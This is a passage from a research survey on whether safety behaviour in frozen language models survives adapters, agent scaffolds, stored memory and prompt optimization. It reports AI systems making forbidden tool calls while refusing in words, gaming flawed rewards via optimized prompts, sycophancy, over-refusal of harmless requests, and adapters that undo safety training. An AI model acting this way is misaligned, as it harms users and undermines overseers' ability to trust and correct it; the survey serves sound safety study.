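Whether the middle layers are the right ones to freeze depends on where refusals are located. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied chosen groups of weights from a safety-trained model into an otherwise matching model without that training. In each layer of these models, an attention part moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position.

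The researchers selected 100 harmful requests that the safe model refused and the other model answered. Copying all the safe model's MLP weights into the other model produced 61 refusals, and copying all its attention weights produced 8. MLPs in this design have roughly seven times as many weights as the attention parts, which may explain some of the difference. Copying the whole model would produce 100 refusals, because the safe model refused every selected request. At least 31 refusals therefore needed a combination of weights that neither copy provided, so they can't be attributed to either group alone.

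Copying the MLP weights also transferred some of the safe model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. Of 100 harmless requests that the safe model refused, the model with copied MLP weights refused 33, and the model with copied attention weights refused 2.

Zong and colleagues copied blocks of four layers within the MLPs. They added blocks one at a time, choosing whichever helped most, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, across two pairs of models and three sets of requests. However, the differences between blocks were small. On the 100 requests, that block alone produced 13 refusals, and the next best produced 11. In the second pair of models it never produced more than 2 refusals out of 30 requests, and on one set of requests every block scored zero, so a tie-breaking rule decided the order. In the first pair, the count rose to 64 with six blocks and fell to 61 with the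 seventh.

So refusals are concentrated to some degree, but much less than the 3% that Wei and colleagues removed might suggest. Breaking a mechanism takes fewer changes than rebuilding it elsewhere. Damage to a few weights can stop a model from refusing even if refusing depends on hundreds of others, just as removing the fuel pump stops a car even though driving depends on many other parts.

### Can one direction make a model bad?

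Besides removing refusals, an adapter can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as careless medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from the loss of refusals, which only makes the model more willing to do harm when asked. It cites Turner and colleagues (2025) as showing that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment.

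In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a rank-1 adapter on a frozen 32-billion-parameter model made 10.4% of the model's answers to broad questions misaligned. A larger, rank-8 adapter made 7.4% misaligned. In the same study, adapters spread misalignment from both bad medical advice and insecure code. Full training, which changes every weight, spread it to about 22% of answers when the data was bad medical advice, but to about 0% when the data was insecure code, where the harm is less overt.

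One possible explanation is that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn to write insecure code and nothing else, so training produces a cruder change with wider effects. If so, the small size of adapters would itself be a safety problem. However, the comparison rests on single training runs, and the result for medical advice shows that full training can also have wider effects.

The adapter more likely selects tendencies that the frozen model already had than contains the bad values itself. A single rank-1 adapter attached to one matrix can only add more or less of one fixed pattern, so it has no room for separate instructions on how to give bad financial advice, be hostile and deceive. The frozen layers after it must turn that one pattern into all these kinds of behaviour, which they can do only if they already respond to it in that way. On one account, which a later section discusses,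 the pattern corresponds to a persona that the model learned in pretraining.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, trained an adapter for the image generator FLUX.1 on pictures of Pokémon. Before training, 3% of the model's pictures contained an artist's signature, even when the prompt mentioned one. Afterwards, 25% did, although none of the training pictures had signatures. The adapter must have selected an ability the model already had.

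Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer some evidence of selection in language models. Before any narrow training, they recorded the internal activity of models reading test questions. From these recordings they could predict how well aligned the answers to each question would be after that training. They could do this even with recordings from the pretrained model, before it had learned to follow instructions. This result fits the idea that training draws on tendencies already present. It would also occur if some questions are easier to answer badly than others, since the recordings reflect what the question is about.

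The rates need some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work showing that the measured rate shifts substantially when different judges score the same answers, and it describes the cause as unresolved.

Even an adapter that is little more than a switch carries some of the values by the swap test, because replacing it changes the system's conduct. The frozen model carries some too, if a different one would respond to the same pattern harmlessly. An adapter's weights also contain some trace of its training objective. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for one small model. Some were trained to prefer answers that people had judged more harmful, and others to prefer answers that people had judged less helpful. A simple classifier could tell these two groups apart from the adapters' weights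 alone, without running the model. With adapters from the first group, the model complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% with ordinary adapters.

The classifier made no mistakes on its test sets, but these contained 11 adapters at most. It failed on adapters built by a different method. These left the model unable to write coherent text, yet the classifier rated every one of them healthier than every adapter in the two bad groups. A developer who screened uploaded adapters this way would catch only the kinds of bad adapter that the classifier was trained on.

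### When the adapter carries the safety

Safe behaviour can come from the adapter rather than the frozen model. Training a model to reason at length often weakens its refusals, and the usual remedy, further safety training, tends to make its reasoning worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, froze three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and trained only a small adapter on harmful requests paired with refusals. The models became about as safe as they did with full training, and their scores in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to the original ones. A rank 1 adapter was enough to achieve this. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adapters in the middle third of the layers did better than those in early or late layers, which loosely agrees with Zong and colleagues' findings.

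Here, removing the adapter removes the safety. Together with the result from Lermen and colleagues, this suggests that recognising a harmful request and deciding what to do about it are fairly separate in these models. A small adapter can stop a safety-trained model from refusing, or make a model refuse that mostly doesn't. Both adapters are too small to contain an account of what counts as harmful, so the frozen weights presumably provide it.

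Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain why so small an adapter leaves reasoning intact with a simplified linear model. Suppose the adapter's rank exceeds what the new task needs by Δ. The error that it adds to the old task is then at most about

C × Δ/d,

where C is the error of a model that always outputs zero and d measures how many directions the old ability is spread over. If refusing needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 8, Δ is 7. With an ability spread over 118 directions, the damage is at most about 6% of C. With one spread over 15, it could be nearly half. Reasoning, they argue, is an ability of the first kind.

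When Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried the method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned to follow instructions but not to reason at length, it no longer gave a good balance of safety and usefulness. They take this as support for the theory, since following instructions is plausibly a simpler ability. But the model was also much smaller than the others, which could explain the result equally well. The theory also assumes that the two tasks use entirely separate directions in the input. Harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, like those in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, would violate that assumption, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman deliberately left disguised requests out of their tests.

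What happens to a safety adapter when somebody trains the model further? Kim and colleagues studied this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They trained a safety adapter S to suppress nudity, then trained a second adapter F on harmless cartoon pictures. With two different ways of making S, the share of images with exposed bodies changed as follows, averaged over three sets of cartoons:

| | First method (ESD) | Second method (SDD) |
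| --- | --- | --- |
| S alone, before further training | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| F trained with S attached | 17.1% | 29.1% |
| F trained without S, S put back afterwards | 6.1% | 1.8% |

Algebra shows how the order could matter so much. Let W₀ be the original weights and T the weights that would suit the new pictures best. If S is attached during training, the model uses W₀ + S + F, so F moves toward T − W₀ − S, which includes the exact reverse of S. A robot's learner can cancel its base policy by the same subtraction. If S is absent during training, F moves toward T − W₀, and S keeps its effect when someone reattaches it.

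Two further experiments suggest that F does learn the reverse of S. Subtracting F from the original model, instead of adding it, reduced nudity somewhat, as S would have done. And when Kim and colleagues trained F on five photographs of sneakers with S attached, then removed S, 62% of the resulting images were harmful, compared with 32% for an F trained without S. So F had learned to counteract the safety adapter, not just to work without it, even though the data contained nothing harmful and training did not reward harmful images.

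This is a rare case where a safety component survives further learning, because the learner is trained without it. A learner trained under a filter, by contrast, can learn what the filter does. The protection was weaker for a broader category of inappropriate images, whose rate rose from 41.4% to 48.7% even with the separate training. The protection also depends on someone putting the safety adapter back, and an adapter is a small file that users can leave out as easily as they can add it.

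### Repairing an adapter after training

A developer who doesn't control how people train their adapters may still be able to correct the finished product. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu and colleagues start from the difference that alignment made to the weights,

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned,

which anyone can calculate when a company publishes both versions of a model. For each layer, they project the adapter's update onto the directions in which V changed the weights. If the projected update differs too much from the original one, they use the projected version in its place. This requires no new data and no further training.

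After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on purely harmful examples, the repair cut the attack success rate from 95.8% to 3.0%. But the repair projected every layer, and the repaired model scored almost exactly the same as the original on both safety and usefulness, so the repair may have done little more than delete the adapter. This is hard to rule out because the formula changes the update's size as well as its direction.

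A better test of the repair is whether the adapter keeps the useful skill it learned. When an adapter learned to summarise dialogues from data that also contained harmful examples, the repair reduced attack success from 45.5% to 8.8%. The score for summaries fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%, still well above the 34% scored by the model without an adapter. In the case where harmless training had raised attack success to 86.7%, the repair reduced it to 6.7%.

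CSULoRA makes a gentler correction. It finds the main directions of V on both the input and the output side of each matrix, and splits the adapter's update into four pieces according to whether each side lies within them. The piece that lies within them on both sides stays as it is. Each of the others keeps a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of its size, where

λ = the piece's energy/(energy of the untouched piece + 5% of the total),

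and energy is the sum of the squared numbers. Suppose 10% of an update's energy is in the untouched piece and 70% is in the piece that lies outside on both sides. Then λ is 0.70/0.15, or about 4.7, and that piece keeps about 18% of its size.

In tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, CSULoRA cut attack success from 60.6% to 1.7% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 48.9% to 1.4% on Gemma-3-4B. It lost 3.8 of the 9.4 points that the adapter had added to instruction following on Llama, and none on Gemma. Safe LoRA, with its default threshold, left attack success at 62.1% on Llama but reduced it to 4.0% on Gemma. A repair can therefore work well on one model and fail on another, and CSULoRA has results for only two models, both small.

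Both repairs assume that the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights shows which directions are safe. But the same training also taught the model to hold a conversation and follow instructions, so V mixes safety with those abilities. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that a separate safe subspace exists. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge this and call their subspace a proxy with no formal guarantee. They also counted refusals by matching phrases, so a response that refused politely and then helped anyway would have counted as a refusal.

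CSULoRA's correction restricts the direction of an update but not its size, so doubling the whole adapter doubles what is left after the correction. Hsu and colleagues warn that people who know how Safe LoRA works might design adapters to get around it. The published tests cover adapters trained without taking the correction into account. If a learner received its reward only after the correction, the correction would be a fixed part of its environment, and training would favour whatever harmful updates passed through.

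## Do a frozen model's refusals survive when a scaffold runs it as an agent?

Unlike an adapter, a scaffold does not change the computation that a model performs. If neither the model nor the scaffold learns anything, and the model still refuses less as an agent than it did in a chat window, the cause must be its surroundings.

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and concluded that a model's safety training doesn't fully transfer once the model has tools, memory and autonomy. The amount that transfers varies a lot, and some scaffolds make a model refuse more than it does without one.

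### Three scaffolds and the same questions

Gringras gave six leading models from early 2026 the same test questions, directly and through three scaffolds:

- In a reason-and-act loop, the model writes down a thought, may call a tool, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds.
- In multi-agent review, the model answers, a second copy with different instructions criticises the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may revise it once.
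- In map-reduce delegation, the model splits the task into sub-questions, separate calls to the model (the workers) answer one each, and a final call combines their answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. One tests for social bias, one for common misconceptions, and one for flattery, which here means agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses. The fourth tests refusals, with 125 unsafe requests and 375 harmless ones, many of which look unsafe. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and added the flattery test in a later addendum. The final dataset had 60,112 scored answers.

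| | Safe answers | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 75.9% | |
| Reason-and-act loop | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent review | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce delegation | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

Gringras decided in advance to treat any difference under 2 points as negligible. The loop and the review both stayed within that margin. Map-reduce exceeded it, producing one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

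The result for the loop is weaker evidence about agents than it looks, because the loop's only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the prompt, none of which can do any damage. The models called a tool in about a quarter of runs. The experiment shows that the loop hardly changed what the models said, but it didn't test what they would do with a tool that sends money.

The average for the review also combines two opposite effects. In the bias test, a passage describes two people and a question asks which of them did something. When the passage doesn't say, the right answer is that nobody can tell. With a reviewer, the models got 98.6% of these questions right, up from 96.8%. But when the passage did contain the answer, their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, apparently because the reviewer's checks for bias led them to abandon correct answers as well as prejudiced ones.

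Gringras then tested chains of four calls, varying only how sternly the model was told to look for bias. With mild instructions, no model's accuracy changed by more than 4 points. With aggressive ones, Mistral Large 2 lost 22 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 2.3. The wording of the instructions therefore matters more than the number of calls, and how much it matters depends on the model.

### What the workers never saw

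Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but map-reduce rarely passed the answer options to its workers. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found the options in 75 of the inputs to the step that splits the question, but in none of the inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers therefore almost always answered open questions, and the final call, which did have the options, had to choose one based on their answers.

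To measure the effect of the missing options, Gringras put them back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. So a good part of the 7.3 points comes from a change in the test, because the part of the system that answered was no longer given the same question.

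The missing options can't be the whole explanation, though. DeepSeek's rate of biased answers on the undecidable questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce, but the five models in a separate experiment gave unbiased answers 99% of the time when they received the full question without any options. The splitting must have removed or added something else that contributed, and Gringras's comparisons can't show what it was.

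On the refusal benchmark, map-reduce raised the average score by 8.4 points, largely because the models refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 37.1% of them, down from 57.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer unsafe requests, 104 out of 125 instead of 118. Both changes could come from the models becoming less likely to refuse in general. Because the benchmark has three harmless requests for every unsafe one, such a shift would mostly raise the score. Real delegation carries a further risk, because subtasks that each look harmless can combine into a harmful task.

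### Why the models moved in opposite directions

The map-reduce scaffold made Opus 4.6 more prone to flattery and Llama 4 less so. The share of cases in which Opus resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

One possible reason is that the models wrote their own sub-questions. Both ran in the same scaffold, but Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in the sub-questions for half of the items, and Llama did so for a quarter. Opus resisted the user's opinion 18.7% of the time when it mentioned them and 46.0% when it didn't. For Llama the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the items that prompt a model to mention the user's politics may be the harder ones. If the explanation is right, though, the frozen model was writing part of its own input, and a developer couldn't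 predict the scaffold's effect from its code alone.

Over the whole study, the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. The scaffold's share is small mostly because each answer is either safe or unsafe, which makes individual answers vary widely. When about 74% are safe, the variance of a single answer is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The four averages in the table have a variance of about 0.0009, a little under 0.5% of that. Even an extra unsafe answer in every 14 therefore accounts for only about half a percent of the variance.

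Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested, an awkward overlap that Gringras discusses at length. Without Opus's results, the loss under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main finding still holds.

### From answers to actions

Gringras put questionnaires inside scaffolds, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that questionnaires are the wrong way to measure an agent's safety. In their example, a language model works inside an AI company and is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model would read a few short paragraphs explaining the situation and pointing out that it could secretly copy itself, then answer whether it would. An agent in the same position would find an email about the new version among messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and gossip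 about a rival laboratory. Nobody would point out that it could copy itself, and to do so it would have to carry out the copying command by command rather than answer yes or no.

They say that the two cases differ in what the model reads, what it can do, how its surroundings respond and how it processes this internally. A good answer predicts good conduct only if none of these differences matters. The questionnaire also relies on the model to predict its own behaviour and report it honestly. They accept that it is still an open empirical question whether answers carry over to conduct.

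In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested a simple case, in which the scaffold was only a list of tools the model could call, with no memory or planner. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets. One version of each request was plain chat. Another gave the model tools for things like placing a trade or retrieving a patient's record, and a third added the kind of pressure people use to get past a model's refusals. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as switching on access to protected data.

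The five open models refused between 44% and 76% of harmful requests in chat. The researchers then counted how often a model made an unsafe call, under ordinary tool prompts, on a request that it had refused in chat. The last column below follows from their overall rates:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call on requests refused in chat | Unsafe call on the other requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
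| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat gave some indication of how a model would act as an agent. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe tool call on a request it had refused in chat as on one it hadn't. But for Qwen, which ranked near the top in chat refusals, a refusal lowered the rate only from 62% to 52%. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls isn't very reassuring either, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

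The tool prompts often include an instruction to use a particular tool, whereas the chat prompts never mention tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the wording and the tools together, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

In some cases, Gemma refused and made the forbidden tool call in the same reply. One user asked it to "quietly" pull a patient's full record without an access request. Gemma answered that it couldn't, explained why, and called the record tool with protected health information switched on, for a patient number the user had never supplied. In another case, it wrote that it had only simulated a call and wouldn't execute it. These calls seem to have been intended as illustrations. A scaffold would still have run them, releasing the patient's record in the first case, because it executes calls regardless of the surrounding text. This kind of failure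 may come more from misunderstanding the tool interface than from a willingness to do harm.

The mismatch also occurs in larger models than the small open ones. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, they found 219 cases, out of roughly 4,500 runs with forbidden requests, in which a model refused in words but attempted the forbidden call. They judged the verbal refusal from the last message, written after all the tool calls had finished. Some of these models may therefore have looked up the data and then declined to reveal it, in which case the disposition to refuse survived but took effect only after the forbidden call.

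When only the system prompt changed, between versions that stressed safety, encouraged tool use or were neutral, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected. Gupta and colleagues also found that a safety prompt cut unsafe calls on refused requests from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, blocking forbidden calls when models tried to make them didn't reduce the number of attempts.

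### The refusal direction

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models. While a model reads a prompt, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every position in the text. The researchers took the list x at the position where the model is about to start its reply. They averaged it over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1:

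r = (average for harmful − average for harmless) / length of the difference.

This is the refusal direction, r. The strength of the refusal signal for a new prompt is x · r, which measures how far the prompt's list, x, extends in that direction. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing such a direction suppresses a chat model's refusals, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

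When tools were available, the signal for harmful requests became weaker in four of the five models. In all five, prompts with a weaker signal were more likely to lead to unsafe calls. The AUC, which is the chance that a random prompt that led to an unsafe call has a weaker signal than a random prompt that didn't, was between 0.76 and 0.86, where 0.5 would be guessing. The results for Qwen, Mistral and Gemma fit a natural explanation, which is that the model uses the same signal to decide whether to act as it does to decide whether to answer, and that the tool setting weakens it. In those three models, the direction calculated from tool prompts was close to the one from chat, but in Llama and Command R the two directions were quite different.

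If the weakened signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. The researchers reran the tool prompts and set the signal to the value it had in the matching chat prompt:

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Model made a safe call instead | Model made no call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |
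| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |

Gemma's 90% is based on about 40 unsafe calls. In every model, most of the improvement came from making no call at all, and 80% to 96% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than what it does when it acts. At the highest strength that left Qwen's text coherent, the signal cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful prompts, but it also cut tool use on harmless prompts from 66% to 48%.

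The name "refusal direction" may be misleading. Removing the direction lowered chat refusals in Command R, Mistral and Llama, as expected, but raised them from 78% to 94% in Qwen and, with a slightly adjusted method, from 66% to 100% in Gemma. The researchers had defined the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so in Qwen and Gemma it may mostly reflect whether a request looks harmful, without causing the refusal. Only Command R's direction passed a check that removing it leaves the model's handling of harmless prompts nearly unchanged. The direction could still be useful for monitoring, since it can predict unsafe calls without causing them.

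### A scaffold that adds refusals

A scaffold can also make refusing easier. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold called MOSAIC, in which the model first writes a plan. It may then write a separate safety check, which considers factors such as possible harm and whether the action can be undone. Next, it calls either an ordinary tool or a refusal tool that ends the task. The researchers also trained smaller models to use MOSAIC, but they couldn't train GPT-4o or GPT-5, so they gave those two only the instructions and the refusal tool.

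AgentHarm is a benchmark that pairs each malicious agent task with a harmless version. Refusals of the harmful tasks rose from 0% to 92% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 91% for GPT-5. Refusals of the harmless versions also rose, from 0% to 19% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 24% for GPT-5.

The zeros need explaining because Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, found a very high refusal rate when they ran GPT-5 on tasks from the same benchmark and had a language model judge whether its replies were refusals. The plain agents in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison had no refusal tool. GPT-5 probably often declined in a way that didn't count as a refusal, or failed to finish the harmful task for other reasons. Its harm score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the harmful task an agent completes, was already only 0.11 without the scaffold.

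The harm scores are therefore a better measure of MOSAIC's effect. GPT-4o's fell from 0.31 to 0.07 without any change to its weights, while GPT-5's fell only from 0.11 to 0.06. The scaffold also reduced how often GPT-4o followed instructions that an attacker had planted in the prompt, from 76% to 21% of the time, and GPT-4o still completed about as many ordinary tasks.

Among the harmful tasks that the models didn't refuse, the harm score rose from 0.31 to 0.67 for GPT-4o and from 0.11 to 0.57 for GPT-5. The rise probably reflects which tasks were left, rather than the scaffold making the models more dangerous. Fewer than 10% of harmful tasks were in this group, and the models presumably hadn't recognised them as harmful, so they completed them properly. A safety check by the same frozen model can only catch harm that the model can recognise.

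### When the context gets long

An agent on a long job also accumulates a lot of text. Hadeliya and colleagues took AgentHarm tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, such as random tokens, Wikipedia articles or fiction. With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusals fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to about half their starting level according to the main text. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

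Grok's drop in refusals didn't mean more harm, because by 200,000 tokens of its advertised 2-million-token context it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks fell by half as its refusals rose, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of those refusals. A model that can no longer follow its task may refuse it, or produce nothing useful, for reasons unrelated to whether the task is harmful.

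Performance held up better when the padding came before the task. Agents usually have the less favorable order, with instructions first and tool results accumulating after them. Hadeliya and colleagues used only the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so performance on harder tasks might drop with less padding. They also found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had started work. The statistics don't distinguish these from early refusals, but an agent that refuses late may already have collected data or contacted an outside service.

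### Swapping the model inside the scaffold

These experiments all hold the model fixed and change its surroundings. David and Gervais (2026) came close to the swap test in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*. They kept the scaffold, tools and tasks the same and replaced four safety-trained models with versions that other people had altered to refuse less. The tasks were authorised security work, such as finding a flaw the researchers had planted in code, so a refusal would have been a mistake.

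With the larger Gemma 4 model, the safety-trained version succeeded in 0.7% of runs and the less restricted one in 14.0%. The recorded refusal rate for this pair was zero, so refusals don't appear to explain the gap. The less restricted version also did better on ordinary programming tasks unrelated to security. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the safety-trained version did slightly better, at 5.3% against 2.0%. The altered version of Llama 3.1 couldn't follow the format for calling tools.

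Removing a model's refusals evidently changes other things about it too, and these changes can matter more than the lost refusals when the model runs as an agent. The altered Llama might have looked like the safest model in a swap test for values, because it couldn't misuse tools it was unable to call. The evaluator has to check that both models can do the harmless version of the job before drawing conclusions about their dispositions from such a test.

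## What changes when prompts, memory or a trained planner learn around frozen weights?

The scaffolds in those experiments stayed the same from one task to the next, but many agents now keep information between tasks. An essay on AI memory, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, compares a frozen language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories but manages with diaries and notebooks. For the model, these are project files, summaries of old conversations and stored instructions, which the scaffold puts back into the prompt. If the system edits them according to how well it did, it is learning, even though the model's weights don't change.

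A system can learn around frozen weights by storing notes on past cases, by rewriting its instructions and keeping the version that scores best, or by using reward to train a second model that directs the frozen one. In each case, the reward affects the frozen model only through the text in its prompt. The frozen model can therefore refuse, whereas a robot's base policy can't refuse a correction that a learner adds to its action.

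### Notes on past cases

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the usual cycle. The agent attempts a task and gets feedback. It condenses the attempt into a short note, such as a procedure that worked, and stores the note in a memory M. When a new task x arrives, the scaffold picks out the relevant notes M(x), and the frozen model responds to

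[x; M(x)],

which is the task with the notes attached. Feedback changes the agent's behaviour by changing what the notes say. The model can still refuse when it reads the new task. It can also refuse during the original attempt, in which case the memory may record a refusal instead of a procedure.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent went through three rounds of ordinary software problems and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs:

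| | Refused | Succeeded at the harmful task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the strategies | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With the strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With the strategies and a warning | 66.9% | 13.1% |

Warning the model that its memories were only for reference and that it had to decide for itself restored less than a third of the lost refusals. Harm rose much less than refusals fell, because in a quarter of cases the agent with strategies neither refused nor succeeded.

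This comparison can't separate the content of the strategies from the effect of a longer prompt, and Hadeliya and colleagues found that even random padding can change how often a model refuses. Zhao and colleagues ran a control for this. They let agents store notes from harmless web tasks only, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful ones. In the control, they removed the notes and made the standing instructions longer by the same amount. These are the results for five models:

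| Model | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

So the content of the notes accounts for most of the rise. In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of harmful tasks, with the agents drawing on a fixed set of notes. The harmful rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 points. GPT-4o also became less safe when it retrieved more notes at a time, even though each note was harmless.

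The memory therefore carries some of the system's values under the swap test, although it contains only tips for harmless work. The agents were never rewarded for doing harm. Their refusals weakened as a side effect of learning something else, as happened with adapters trained on ordinary instructions. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and concluded that the agent had mostly learned from the notes how to continue a task, and never when to stop.

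In some of these cases, the notes had shown the agent the right output format, so it completed a harmful task that it had previously tried and failed to do. This explained 39% of Claude's changed responses in a simulated household, but only 9% on the web. So part of the measured loss of safety is a gain in ability, and the agent may never have been disposed to refuse those tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also let agents store experience from 50 harmful tasks. With GPT-4o, notes on how to complete such tasks made the agent steadily less safe. Notes that recorded refusals prevented much of the decline, even when mixed with the first kind, but they also led the agent to complete fewer harmless tasks.

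Feedback can also directly favour the wrong behaviour. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past actions and ratings in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models along with a new request. In one case, a medical agent whose soothing advice had earned good ratings told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models made such choices in about 72% of cases on average, and never without the histories. The researchers designed the histories to elicit these choices, so the rate doesn't show how often they would happen in real use.

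They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, in which the agent built up its own history. It behaved well at first. Then, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. The result comes from one model and ten test questions at each check, but it suggests that a single incident can be enough to change an agent's behavior. However, safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse refunds, so the frozen model had no strong tendency to refuse them that the memory had to overcome. *MemEvoBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to 36 types of risk in seven domains and mixes correct and misleading memories.

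### Instructions rewritten by trial and score

The second way of learning uses two frozen models. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studies GEPA, a method in which an executor performs tasks under a system prompt and an optimizer rewrites that prompt. The program runs the executor on a batch of tasks and shows the optimizer the prompt, the answers and the rewards. The optimizer then proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates for further rewriting. At the end, the program returns the candidate with the highest average score.

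A harmful instruction has to get past both models, since the optimizer must be willing to write it and the executor must be willing to follow it. Biddulph and Carroll tested this with three flawed rewards:

- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to whoever followed the hint.
- In conversations about delusional ideas, the executor earned reward for agreeing with users whose history showed that they trusted AI uncritically, and for sensible answers to everyone else.
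- In a word puzzle, the instructions asked the executor to criticise its own solution, but the grader read the criticism and marked the solution down.

The optimizers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They seemed reluctant to suggest exploiting the reward, probably because of their safety training, so in most runs the researchers asked them to look for exploits. The optimizers then wrote exploits into the prompts, and the executor, Qwen3-30B-A3B, followed them. One prompt for the second task told the executor to check whether a user consulted professionals or acted on advice without review, then to debunk the suspicions of users who consulted professionals and confirm the suspicions of those who didn't.

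Prompts that caused frequent cheating usually described the trick in plain words. The same tricks appeared less consistently in the written reasoning of models that had learned them through reinforcement learning. When another language model deleted these descriptions from the prompts, cheating fell and performance on the intended task rose, although the flawed reward went down. The edit did not change the executor's weights, so the prompt caused much of the cheating.

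In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph reports that phrases left in the prompt after the edit sometimes still led the executor to cheat indirectly. A prompt can also omit a trick that the frozen model already uses. In an early version of the word puzzle, the executor rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt said, so optimization didn't favour an instruction against it. Reading the prompt shows what the search added to the frozen model's behaviour, but a clean prompt is no evidence that the whole system behaves well.

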